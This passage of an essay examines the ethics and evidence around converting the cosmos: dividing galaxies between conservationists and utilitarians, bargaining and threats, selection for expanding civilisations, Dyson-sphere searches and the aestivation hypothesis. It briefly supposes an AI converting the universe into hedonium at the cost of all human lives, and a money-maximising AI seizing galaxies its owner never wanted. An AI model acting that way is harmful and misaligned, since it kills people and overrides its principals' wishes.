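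Colonies could also create new dangers. Gottlieb discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warnings about war, totalitarian rule and the use of asteroids as weapons. Distance makes some of these dangers harder to control. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can't hold together if a one-way message takes more than about three months. A message to the nearest star would take at least 4.2 years, so settlers there would probably govern themselves and might come to hold very different values. The same distance would help protect them from disasters elsewhere.

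Gottlieb reserves the term "catastrophe of suffering" for futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been, so colonisation doesn't qualify merely because more people means more suffering. He considers a future in which ten billion people live on Earth much as they do now, while two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems and half a million on Mars are sicker still. He thinks most reasonable theories favour this future over one without the settlements, as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. A strong negative utilitarian would reject it because of the illness alone. Gottlieb leans towards colonising space, but without much confidence.

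An agent's attitude to risk can also change its decision, even if it gives happiness and suffering equal weight. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* defends decision rules that give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities would. Suppose converting a galaxy has a 60% chance of producing 100 units of value and a 40% chance of producing −100. The expected value is 20, so an agent that maximises expected value converts it. A more cautious agent might start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement of 200 multiplied by the square of its probability. This gives −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so the agent leaves the galaxy empty. It would still convert the galaxy if success were certain.

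## Dividing the universe between preservation and conversion

A conservationist who loves the Earth and a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy minds have opposite plans for the Earth's atoms. But the conservationist needs only one planet, or at most one galaxy, and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the two can agree on a division, the utilitarian can convert nearly all the unused matter without anyone having to outvote the conservationist.

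### The cosmic genie

Writing for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, Baum and Owe begin with a thought experiment in which people discover a genie that will grant one wish. The genie can do anything physically possible to all the matter within reach, as fast as physics allows. It can't do moral reasoning, so people have to tell it what to aim for and can't just ask it to do whatever is right.

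If people ask the genie for as much welfare as possible, it may well start by replacing them. Evolution produced human bodies, and their atoms could probably be arranged better by any moral standard. Baum and Owe ask whether people should accept a replacement that is superior in every morally relevant respect if it means all humans die. Favouring a species just because it is one's own looks like prejudice, but it seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love.

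Their proposal, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, avoids this choice by dividing the universe. The genie preserves the Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and makes the rest of the accessible universe as good as possible. The proposal leaves three variables open: where to draw the boundary, what to optimise beyond it, and what to do inside it. (Their paper was a 2022 preprint. Baum (2026) published a version as sole author in the journal *Futures*, and describes the inner region as staying in roughly its current condition.)

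Dividing the universe is attractive mainly because neither side gives up much. Apart from sending out five space probes, life on Earth has done little beyond the Solar System except observe it. The division might also prevent a war, since people who fear that advanced technology will replace humanity would have less reason to fight its developers. It also provides some insurance, because if the genie misunderstands a wish for happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces, the Earth survives unless the same mistake leads the genie to cross the boundary.

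Baum and Owe suggest that the Binary could be the best arrangement, not just a compromise. Suppose that keeping the Earth as it is has a value of 10, keeping a dead planet of the same mass has a value of 1, and the best thing anyone could build from either has a value of 5. The genie should then keep the Earth and convert the dead planet. This argument supports a much smaller preserve than the argument from compromise, because most of the Milky Way seems no more special than anywhere else.

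Someone who wants the best possible universe will regard an unimproved Earth as a waste, and Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively refute this objection. Others might prefer humans and their superiors to live side by side, perhaps with humans as pets. Baum and Owe reply that beings who enjoyed having Earth's creatures around would probably enjoy them more on an intact Earth. Another objection is that if the future might contain infinite value, adding or removing a planet doesn't change the total. That is a problem for any theory that adds up value across space and time, so it gives no particular reason to reject the Binary.

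The last objection is that the genie should leave the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe doubt this because the Earth seems far more valuable than any other known planet. It is almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into a dead planet would be an improvement, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. They add that the beauty of alien landscapes may not support the objection, since the genie could make them more beautiful.

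This is persuasive if we judge planets by what they contain. But someone who values natural processes can agree that Earth is better than Mars and still object to remaking Mars, because they object to the act of remaking a planet. They would object to turning Earth into another Mars for the same reason.

### One galaxy in 20 billion

Bostrom proposed a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that acts on the correct morality, which turns out to require maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because simulating human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, that would leave a hundred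 billion galaxies for hedonium.

With Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the division still looks extremely favourable to both sides. Suppose the utilitarian values each converted galaxy equally, while the conservationists want one natural galaxy and place no extra value on a second. The table shows each side's result as a share of its best possible outcome.

| Division | Utilitarian | Conservationists |
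| --- | --- | --- |
| A coin toss decides who gets everything | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Each side gets half | 50% | 100% |
| The conservationists keep one galaxy | 99.999999995% | 100% |

If the conservationists' utility instead approaches its maximum gradually, with v = 1 − exp(−R), they need about ten galaxies to be nearly satisfied, and the utilitarian loses one part in two billion.

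The share of galaxies claimed rises with the number of claimants. A million groups wanting one galaxy each would take 0.005% of the total, while the world's roughly eight billion people would take 40% if each wanted a private galaxy.

The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that the loss is enormous even though these fractions are tiny. Sparing the Milky Way might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there when 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice can't be justified by pointing to them, just as a murder can't be excused by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

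The objection seems right for a committed utilitarian who could have every galaxy without sacrificing anything, because on a linear view the last galaxy is worth as much as the first. But the fraction matters to someone who gains something, such as peace, by giving up a galaxy.

It might also matter to someone unsure which view is correct. Suppose they give each view a 50% chance and score its best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. Sparing the Milky Way then gains 0.5 on the conservationist view and loses less than a ten-billionth on the linear one. But Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this kind of averaging because it gives the linear view less weight whenever astronomers discover more galaxies.

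### What makes a bargain possible

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers when people with different moral views could reach such an agreement by trade. One of its examples is a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them despite controlling only a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a small group of utilitarians might acquire nearly every galaxy beyond the Milky Way from a majority content to turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia.

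People can trade whenever they value places, materials, times or risks differently. Forethought expects advanced AI to make such trades easier by finding more of them and by enforcing contracts between parties that don't trust each other.

A side that could simply take everything has less reason to trade. Suppose the utilitarian would win a war with probability w and then control all N galaxies. Even if the war did no damage, giving up x galaxies peacefully is better than fighting when

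x < (1 − w)N.

With a 99.9% chance of winning, the utilitarian should be willing to give up as many as 20 million galaxies. Refusing to give up even one makes sense only if the chance of losing is below one in 20 billion.

The conservationists might therefore get more than they need. One standard solution to bargaining problems, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If failure to agree would leave both sides with nothing, the product for conservationists who approach their ceiling gradually is

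(1 − exp(−x)) × (1 − x/N).

This is highest when exp(x) = N + 1 − x, which gives x ≈ 24 galaxies. The utilitarian then loses roughly one part in 840 million.

A superintelligence with no rivals might have less than a one-in-20-billion chance of losing. The conservationists would then have nothing to bargain with, and would get a preserve only if the superintelligence, or whoever built it, cared about preserving something. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, fewer moral views will be represented among them. Majority rule can also prevent trades, because a majority might ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

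When people make an agreement also matters. Many may have modest wishes for themselves and a weaker wish that more resources would always help satisfy. Early on, they might agree to a small share because it covers the modest wishes. Once they are extremely rich, only the weaker wish remains unsatisfied, and Forethought points out that it is much harder to satisfy.

Threats could undo the benefits of trade. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. Conservationists with a small and precious territory are especially vulnerable to such threats. To a utilitarian, the Earth is one planet among a vast number, so they could threaten to melt it while sacrificing almost nothing, and demand nearly anything in return.

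Even rare threats could matter if someone carries them out. If an agent weighs bad things 100 times as heavily as good ones, and threateners use 1% of all resources to make things bad while the rest goes to good things, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. If people carry out some threats, Forethought thinks compromise is likely to produce a mostly great future only on views that cap total value, count goods and bads jointly, and don't weigh bads heavily. If people can prevent such threats, the prospects are good on every kind of view except the linear ones.

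### When a reserve is not enough

Suppose a conservationist values every natural galaxy equally, however many there are. A preserve of one galaxy then provides one part in 20 billion of what they want. This conservationist also has a linear view, and every galaxy one side gains, the other loses. If the two sides divide the universe in half, each gets 50% of what it wants.

The conservationist and the utilitarian can do better if natural places differ in value. Suppose 1% of the matter within reach contains 90% of what the conservationist cares about, such as the most unusual planets and moons. The utilitarian has no reason to prefer converting that matter to converting any other, so if it is preserved and the rest is converted, the conservationist gets 90% of what they want and the utilitarian gets 99%. Baum and Owe describe a similar arrangement, with preserves scattered through a converted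 universe like the holes in Swiss cheese. They intend the preserves mainly for places with inhabitants or other special moral significance, but the same pattern would work for lifeless places.

A rule against altering nature is harder to accommodate. If it applies only to the agent's own actions, the agent can follow it while others convert what they like. But if it forbids anyone to alter lifeless worlds, preserving some of them doesn't make it acceptable to alter the rest. Asking someone who holds this rule to accept the division is like asking an opponent of slavery to accept slavery everywhere except in one country. They might agree because the alternative is worse, but they won't think they got 99% of what they wanted.

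Someone with a suffering-focused view may not want a preserve at all. It would not stop others from building the things they object to, and an intact Earth would still contain animals that starve or are eaten alive. They would rather have a rule about how people treat minds everywhere.

A group focused on preventing suffering may be able to trade its share of the universe for less suffering in the rest. Suppose the group controls 2% of the galaxies and has no use for the matter, while designing all artificial minds to be free of pain would reduce a utilitarian's output by 1%. Without a deal, the utilitarian has 98% of the galaxies at full output. If the utilitarian adopts painless designs in exchange for the other 2%, it has 100% of the galaxies at 99% output, which is slightly better. Forethought expects such deals wherever a minority cares about the welfare of digital minds and improving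 it takes few resources. The deal fails if the suffering-focused group has no power, or if any civilisation on that scale would inevitably create suffering that the group considers unacceptable.

Division is least promising when two sides have linear utility functions and want different structures, such as paperclips and happy minds. Neither side's utility has a ceiling, and both want the same matter. Baum and Owe suggest dividing the universe like a pie and pursuing a different goal in each slice. This could prevent a war, but each side would still get only its slice.

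Two groups dividing the universe could both get more if one structure served both goals. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If a society of blissful and wise people gives each group 90% of what it could have got from the same resources, or any figure above 50%, both should prefer sharing the universe to splitting it in half. However, people with linear views tend to want something very specific, so Forethought doubts that many of them could share in this way. Similar goals can even make things worse. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods agree that worship is important, but neither gains anything from worship of the other's god.

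The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Greening the Universe* proposes spreading flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos. If the ecosystems stay on planets, this plan could coexist with converting other matter into hedonium, because planets catch only a tiny fraction of their star's light and the hedonium could use nearly all the rest. The two plans would conflict only if the supporters of ecosystems also wanted to build habitats out of every asteroid, or if the hedonists needed the planets for raw material.

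### A universe in layers

The essay *Stratified Utopia* extends the division from two regions to many. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or holding weekend parties, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values tend to concern nearby places and the near future, and people can satisfy them with modest resources. Exotic values give equal weight to distant places and times, and no amount of resources fully satisfies them. The essay therefore describes a universe divided into shells around the Earth. The innermost is much like the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out come long-lived humans, then people in virtual worlds, then minds nothing like ours. The outermost shell might contain no conscious beings at all, only matter arranged to satisfy some ideal that nobody today would understand.

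According to the essay, a 99% to 1% split would give both sides about 99% of what they want. But 1% of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million, far more than weekend parties require.

Mundane values could instead govern everything for the first million years, and exotic values afterwards. The essay rejects this because someone's descendants would eventually have to hand over their homes and sacred sites for conversion. Exotic values would also lose more, because about three million galaxies would drift out of reach if nobody set out during the first million years, whereas a permanent preserve around the Earth would put only one off limits.

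*Stratified Utopia* puts the likelihood of such an outcome at about 5%. It would require resources to go to those who value them most, mundane and exotic values to have comparable influence, the two to keep favouring different things, and the division to last. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all four would be about 6%.

The essay argues that layers could result from markets, negotiation, a single ruler with mixed values, or even a war in which each side uses its strength to defend what it values most. Critics reply that a war is more likely to end with one side taking everything. That seems right if the exotic side has a linear view, since it has a use for the nearest galaxy as well as the farthest.

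Mundane values may also create demand for distant galaxies. An AI told to make as much money as possible could go after galaxies that its owner never wanted. People who care about status might want more galaxies than their neighbours. But the essay points out that rarity often matters more than quantity, so a house on Earth might impress people more than an empty galaxy.

Giving one side another galaxy can't settle a conflict over a particular place, such as a hill in Jerusalem that two religions claim. Groups would also compete for the outer shells. If ten shells had equal thickness, the outermost would contain 27% of the volume, or more than five billion galaxies. A utilitarian who wanted happy minds would be unlikely to leave all of that to people who wanted to fill it with matter that feels nothing.

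Finally, the inhabitants of the inner shells would have to trust their neighbours for billions of years. *Stratified Utopia* notes that agreements made today might not bind whoever controls the outer galaxies in the far future. By then the outer civilisation could have 20 billion times the resources of the Milky Way. Conquering one more galaxy would still be worthwhile only if it used up less than a galaxy's worth of resources, so defenders who could force an attacker to use more than that would be fairly safe. But conservationists would have to build the defences from the matter of the galaxy they wanted to preserve.

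## Competition between civilisations and the unaltered sky

A division of the universe binds only the parties who agree to it. Civilisations that began in other galaxies may want the same matter, and some may have had a head start of billions of years. Even if few value systems favour expansion, selection through this competition may leave those few holding nearly all the matter.

Suppose 101 civilisations arise in a region of 10²² stars. A hundred stay at home and use one star each, while the last sends out von Neumann probes and takes the rest. The expander is only about 1% of the civilisations but holds all but one part in 10²⁰ of the stars. This can happen even if few civilisations are inclined to expand. If each independently has a 1% chance of expanding, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance of including at least one expander, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes one.

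None of this bears on which values are plausible. The hundred could all think that bare rock is the best arrangement of matter, and the expander could want paperclips. Nearly all the stars would then become paperclips, although 99% of the civilisations would have preferred to leave them as they were. Selection is evidence about which values would be common among those who hold the matter, but the ranking claim is about values in general.

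### Bubbles in an expanding universe

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, worked out how such a process would fill the universe. His expanders appear at random places, and each sends out a sphere of probes at a fixed speed. Some time after the probes pass, the matter behind them visibly changes. The geometry is that of bubbles forming and growing in a boiling liquid.

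In a simplified version, with space not expanding and new expanders appearing at a constant rate f per unit of volume, the fraction of space still unclaimed after time t is

exp(−(π/3) × f × v³ × t⁴),

where v is the speed of the probes. Speed enters as a cube, so a kind of civilisation that expands ten times more slowly has to be a thousand times as common to claim the same share. In one of Olson's scenarios, slow expanders move at 1% of light speed and fast ones at 50%. The slow ones appear 100,000 times as often, and that is still not quite enough to make up for their speed.

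Civilisations that start expanding earlier also end up with more space. In his default scenario, probes travel at half the speed of light, and roughly one new expander appears every billion years in each cube 4.6 billion light years on a side. Expanders would already hold about 88% of the universe. One that started today would end up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, or roughly 330,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. A very early one could expect hundreds of times more volume than that.

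Olson assumes that some civilisations want to expand and does not try to show that most do. He accepts that most advanced life may turn inward, and notes that his model fits what astronomers see only if aggressive expansion is rare. He also says he measures "success" by volume for convenience, not as a measure of utility.

### The race at the frontier

Selection could also operate among the colonists of a single civilisation. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied economics to a wave of colonists in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds (small craft that found new colonies) might have ten successors if the seeds fly cautiously and one in 100 survives, but only one if they fly faster and one in 1,000 survives. Flying cautiously produces more colonies, but the faster seeds always reach the next star first. Hanson finds that colonists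 at the front of the wave therefore increase their speed until each colony has on average just one surviving successor.

The winners of this race would build little, using whatever speeds up the next launch and leaving the rest. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most tree trunks. In an earlier paper, he suggests that a long-colonised region could look quiet and contain vast unused resources. If he is right, selection for expansion could leave most matter unconverted.

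But most of the territory lies far behind the front, where the race is over. Hanson argues that racing selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind at each star. The settlers could develop and defend the region, since in his model conquering an occupied star takes more resources than it yields. Their values, which he thinks could be almost arbitrary, would then determine what most of the matter became.

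The race also requires many generations, colonists with varied personalities, and nobody able to control them. A strong central government could stop it, but only by acting before the colonists were too far away to threaten or reward. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that there would be enough generations for selection to have much effect. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, they can cover enormous distances in a few steps. He also finds that very fast travel takes little energy compared with what the travellers would gain. A civilisation can first gather resources nearby and then launch at close to the highest speed its probes can survive, beyond which extra energy makes little difference. He still worries about waste, because colonists who leave without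 good ground rules might fight or use up resources too early, and nobody could call them back.

### How much of an advantage do expanders have?

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that agents whose values are more conducive to expansion will come to control more resources. It treats this as trivially true but leaves open how large the effect is, partly because of a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could put off creating happy lives until they had claimed their territory.

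Their only handicap is that their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. If this slows them by one part in a trillion, they fall behind by about a sixtieth of a light year over 16.5 billion light years. If the two civilisations start ten light years apart, the Locusts can't overtake them on their own side within the reachable universe, and each ends up with almost exactly half. The handicap would have to be about 600 times larger for the Locusts to get ahead of them even at the farthest galaxies. If space were infinite and not expanding, any handicap would eventually let the Locusts overtake them.

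*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this convergent preemptive colonisation, in which agents with very different values all grab territory first, so as not to lose it, and pursue their own aims later. The argument covers many of the values in the earlier sections. Even a conservationist can race to claim galaxies in order to protect them. Agents lose if their values keep them from racing, for example because they have a strict rule against altering anything beyond their own system or won't accept some necessary step. One commenter on the essay gave the example of a civilisation that could reach the most advanced technology only by running programs that suffer. If it refused, civilisations with fewer scruples would overtake it.

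The essay predicts that selection will be much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless something fixes the civilisation's values early. Another commenter guessed that selection between civilisations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because selection requires many competing agents and a long time. This guess seems right if Shulman's argument works, because almost everyone who can expand then does so at nearly the same speed. Selection would strongly favour willingness to acquire matter, but would have little effect on whether that matter was used for happy people, paperclips or nature reserves.

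### What astronomers have looked for

If many civilisations have converted matter, we should be able to detect some of the results. A civilisation that collects starlight must eventually release the energy, mostly as heat. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres (swarms of solar collectors around stars) would therefore be dimmer than normal in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

The most careful search so far found no sign of swarms in 129 nearby galaxies. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the galaxies' light across 24 bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared, and no galaxy gave a better fit with a swarm than without one. They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, it could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight.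 They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

The limit is this high because the sample is small. If a fraction q of galaxies had detectable swarms, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. For 129 galaxies, q is about 2.3%. The published limit of 2.6% is slightly higher because the method would miss some swarms. Even 2.6% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be about 500 million.

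Other searches cover more galaxies in less detail. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) used infrared surveys of about 20,000 galaxies to set an upper limit on their waste heat of a few per cent of the Milky Way's starlight. Curtis and colleagues point out that it excluded galaxies whose colours suggest bursts of star formation or an active black hole, and so might have excluded a real civilisation. They also describe B. C. Lacki's 2016 search of roughly three million galaxies for any enclosed behind cold, opaque screens. It found none, but could detect only galaxies that were completely enclosed.

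*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, mentions seven relatively nearby small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Partly built Dyson spheres around them might explain the excess, but nobody has confirmed an artificial cause for any of the seven.

All these searches look for large amounts of fairly concentrated heat, or for one extreme kind of engineering. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a civilisation short of building material would run its computers warm, while one trying to make its energy last would run them very cold. The cold computers would glow at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, where searches have barely begun. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without harvesting whole galaxies, and recommends looking for small artefacts, such as on the Moon. Infrared searches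 would also miss thousand-tonne outposts that a conservationist might send to guard otherwise untouched stars. The null results are therefore good evidence against galaxy-scale conversion in the galaxies surveyed, but very weak evidence against acquisition.

### How much the sky says about values

Let N be the average number of civilisations that have arisen close enough and early enough for astronomers to see their work. Let x be the chance that each has converted matter on a visible scale. If the civilisations arise and decide independently, the chance of an unaltered sky is exp(−Nx).

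Now compare two hypotheses. If values widely favour conversion and civilisations act on them, x might be 0.9. If values restrain nearly everyone, it might be 0.001. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the two hypotheses by the ratio of the chances that each gives to the observation. Starting from even odds, this gives:

| Average number of civilisations (N) | Chance of an unaltered sky if x = 0.9 | Chance of an unaltered sky if x = 0.001 | Updated probability that conversion is widely favoured |
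| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 49.98% |
| 1 | 41% | 99.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.012% | 99% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁹¹ | 37% | practically zero |

If civilisations are very rare, the sky would look unaltered whatever they valued, so its appearance is almost no evidence about their values. But if there are thousands of civilisations, an unaltered sky is overwhelming evidence that something stops them from changing it.

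Nobody knows N, so an unaltered sky is also evidence about N, and it can change our estimate of N more than our view of values. Suppose N is equally likely to be 0.001 or 1,000, whichever hypothesis about values is true. Seeing an unaltered sky then raises the probability that civilisations are rare from 50% to 84%, but lowers the probability that values widely favour conversion only from 50% to 42%.

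An even larger problem with testing the ranking claim this way is that the claim is about most values, and the test can't distinguish a majority from a large minority. With a thousand civilisations, an unaltered sky would be extremely unlikely whether 90% or 40% of them converted matter. It becomes likely only when x, the proportion that convert, is below about one in a thousand. So if civilisations are common, ordinary disagreement about conversion can't explain what astronomers see. Either almost no civilisations prefer conversion, or something stops those that do from acting on that preference.

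The calculation also assumes that we would be around to see the conversion. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) question this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call civilisations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control. If a loud civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light arrives a billion years before its probes. At 99% of light speed, the gap is only about ten million years. Almost everyone who sees an unaltered sky would then be someone the expanders haven't reached yet. In a more extreme scenario from Olson, expanders hold 98.8% of the universe, but their work is visible from only 2.5% of the rest.

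Humans seem to have appeared early, which gives Hanson and colleagues a separate reason to believe in loud aliens. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps in a row, the chance of completing them all is proportional to the available time raised to the power of the number of steps, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most intelligent life should then appear around long-lived stars far in the future, unless something prevents it, as loud civilisations would by filling the universe first. Hanson and colleagues fit their model to the timing of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens, and estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

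This estimate depends on the unlikely steps and on the assumption that long-lived stars have habitable planets. If it is right, though, the sky is compatible with values that strongly favour conversion. They also find that, if loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become loud. So either our galaxy has had almost no civilisations, or almost no civilisations become expanders.

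### Rare civilisations or difficult travel

If civilisations are rare, we don't need their values to explain the unaltered sky. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom cites an estimate of 10²⁰ habitable planets in the visible universe, so an explanation has to account for an enormous number of planets that produced no visible colonisers. He thought an improbable step in evolution explained this much more easily than a universal reluctance to colonise, since it would be extraordinary if no civilisation among billions, and no nation within one, ever launched a probe. He therefore suggested that finding independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would mean that the origin of life is not the improbable step and make it more likely that the step is still ahead of us.

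Expansion might instead be too hard, because probes hit dust and the number needed to get one through grows exponentially with distance. But Sandberg calculates that the mass of a single solar system, converted to energy with perfect efficiency, could launch about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of probes at 96% of light speed towards each star in a supercluster. Unless real engines are vastly less efficient, a patient civilisation could lose almost all its probes and still expand.

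A more likely obstacle is that civilisations destroy themselves before they can convert matter on a large scale. Bostrom worried that the technology needed for self-copying probes might also kill its inventors. The sky could then look unaltered even if civilisations were common and fully in favour of conversion.

### A reason that everyone discovers

Restraint could explain the unaltered sky only if almost every civilisation practised it. That is very unlikely if civilisations choose independently, but their choices may not be independent. All sufficiently advanced cultures might end up alike, an idea Bostrom called the "strong convergence hypothesis".

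Bostrom argues that a civilisation able to build self-copying probes will probably have superintelligent machines soon afterwards, if it doesn't have them already. If there is a sound reason against indiscriminate colonisation, each of these machines might find it. They might then run their civilisations, or explain the reason so clearly that any government would accept it. Even if probes had already left, a superintelligence could build faster ones to catch and destroy them. Bostrom mentions that drugs and brain implants that control motivation might also make civilisations more alike.

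Let c be the probability that such a reason exists and stops everyone. The chance of an unaltered sky becomes

c + (1 − c) × exp(−Nx).

With a thousand civilisations and x = 0.9, independent choices gave a 10⁻³⁹¹ chance of an unaltered sky. If c is even 1%, the chance rises to 1%. Convergence can therefore be quite improbable and still explain an unaltered sky far better than a thousand separate decisions to stay at home.

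It is hard to say what the reason could be. If it is moral, a machine might understand it perfectly and not care, as a paperclip maximiser presumably wouldn't. If it is practical, it has to apply to agents with almost any goal. The best-known practical reason is that self-copying probes might mutate and attack their makers, but Bostrom thought that enough backup copies and independent designs could make such errors extremely unlikely. Fear of an aggressive neighbour is also a reason to expand, since an agreement not to would do little to reassure anyone who suspects that one party hasn't joined.

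In July 2003, Hanson made a similar objection on the Extropians list to the idea that advanced life naturally comes to prefer staying small and invisible. He argued that unless someone has unified control of the universe, evolution continues, and whoever leaves the most descendants wins.

A practical reason would not count against the ranking claim either, because only a reason that changes what agents want, such as a proof that nature deserves to be left alone, would do so.

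Bostrom returned to convergence in writings from 2022 and 2024. He suggested that the most powerful civilisations or other beings, which he calls the cosmic host, might have preferences that amount to norms for everyone else. Civilisations could negotiate such norms if they met, and might settle on the same ones without meeting by working out how others like them would reason. Agreement without contact seems much less likely between civilisations with very different minds, since neither could confidently predict the other.

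A norm against large-scale conversion could keep the sky unaltered, but it might have to be enforced. Sandberg and colleagues point out that one old civilisation could impose the norm on its own members and on any younger civilisations within its territory. To us, this would look like agreement across the whole universe. The enforcer would have had to expand first, so an enforced norm is evidence that at least one civilisation wanted control of the matter.

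### Waiting for a colder universe

The last explanation is that civilisations do want to convert matter, but later. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. In this hypothesis, an early civilisation expands quickly, secures its territory and shuts down nearly everything until the universe is colder.

The reason for waiting comes from Landauer's principle in physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

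E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid this for most operations by making them reversible, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for reuse. The radiation that fills space today has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so an erasure takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. As space expands, the radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and an erasure will take only 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. The same energy will then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

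By comparison, expanding from one galaxy to all 20 billion multiplies a civilisation's resources by only 2 × 10¹⁰. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, used at the end of the wait, would power more computation than the observable universe could today. They expect the real gain to be smaller because, below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, errors come mostly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. A civilisation that stopped waiting at that temperature, after about 270 billion years, would gain a factor of roughly 300 million.

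For this to explain the sky, some civilisations have to mature long before us, expand widely, coordinate well enough that no faction starts early, and hold their territory while dormant. At least some have to choose to wait, and their waiting has to be nearly invisible. Staying nearly invisible is easier than it sounds, because they would not need to put out the stars to save their energy. A star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its life, and a civilisation able to convert mass to energy directly could use the rest later.

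Other losses are larger, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that someone is preventing them. Colliding galaxies fling out gas, stars and dark matter, and cosmic expansion carries whole clusters out of each other's reach. A civilisation that wanted to keep as much mass as possible in one place would have to move galaxies, and astronomers would notice. They have seen no such movement, so any sleepers nearby either want only local resources or don't care whether the parts of their civilisation stay in contact.

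The physics of the argument has a serious problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation doesn't have to dump its heat into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and the universe is full of matter that can hold more disorder than it does now. If a hot body and a cold one together have room for a million more bits of disorder, they can absorb a million erased bits, whether today or in a trillion years. An engine running on the temperature difference between the two bodies can power the erasures without using the background radiation.

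On their account, waiting becomes worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. Even then, it could build a container out of otherwise useless matter, trap some of the background radiation inside, wait for the temperatures inside and outside to diverge, and run an engine on the difference. They conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including the parts that are "thermalized and inert". The same holds for a civilisation that wants to move matter into giant works of art, because friction creates disorder just as computing errors do.

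The criticism seems right to the extent that usable temperature differences are plentiful, as they are now. Bennett and colleagues warn that both their model and the one they criticise leave out much of real cosmology, such as the falling density of the radiation. If their criticism is right, sleeping aliens are a poor explanation for why the sky looks unaltered. A civilisation that followed the critics' advice would also want to stop stars from radiating heat into space, where it can't be recovered, but astronomers still see stars doing this.
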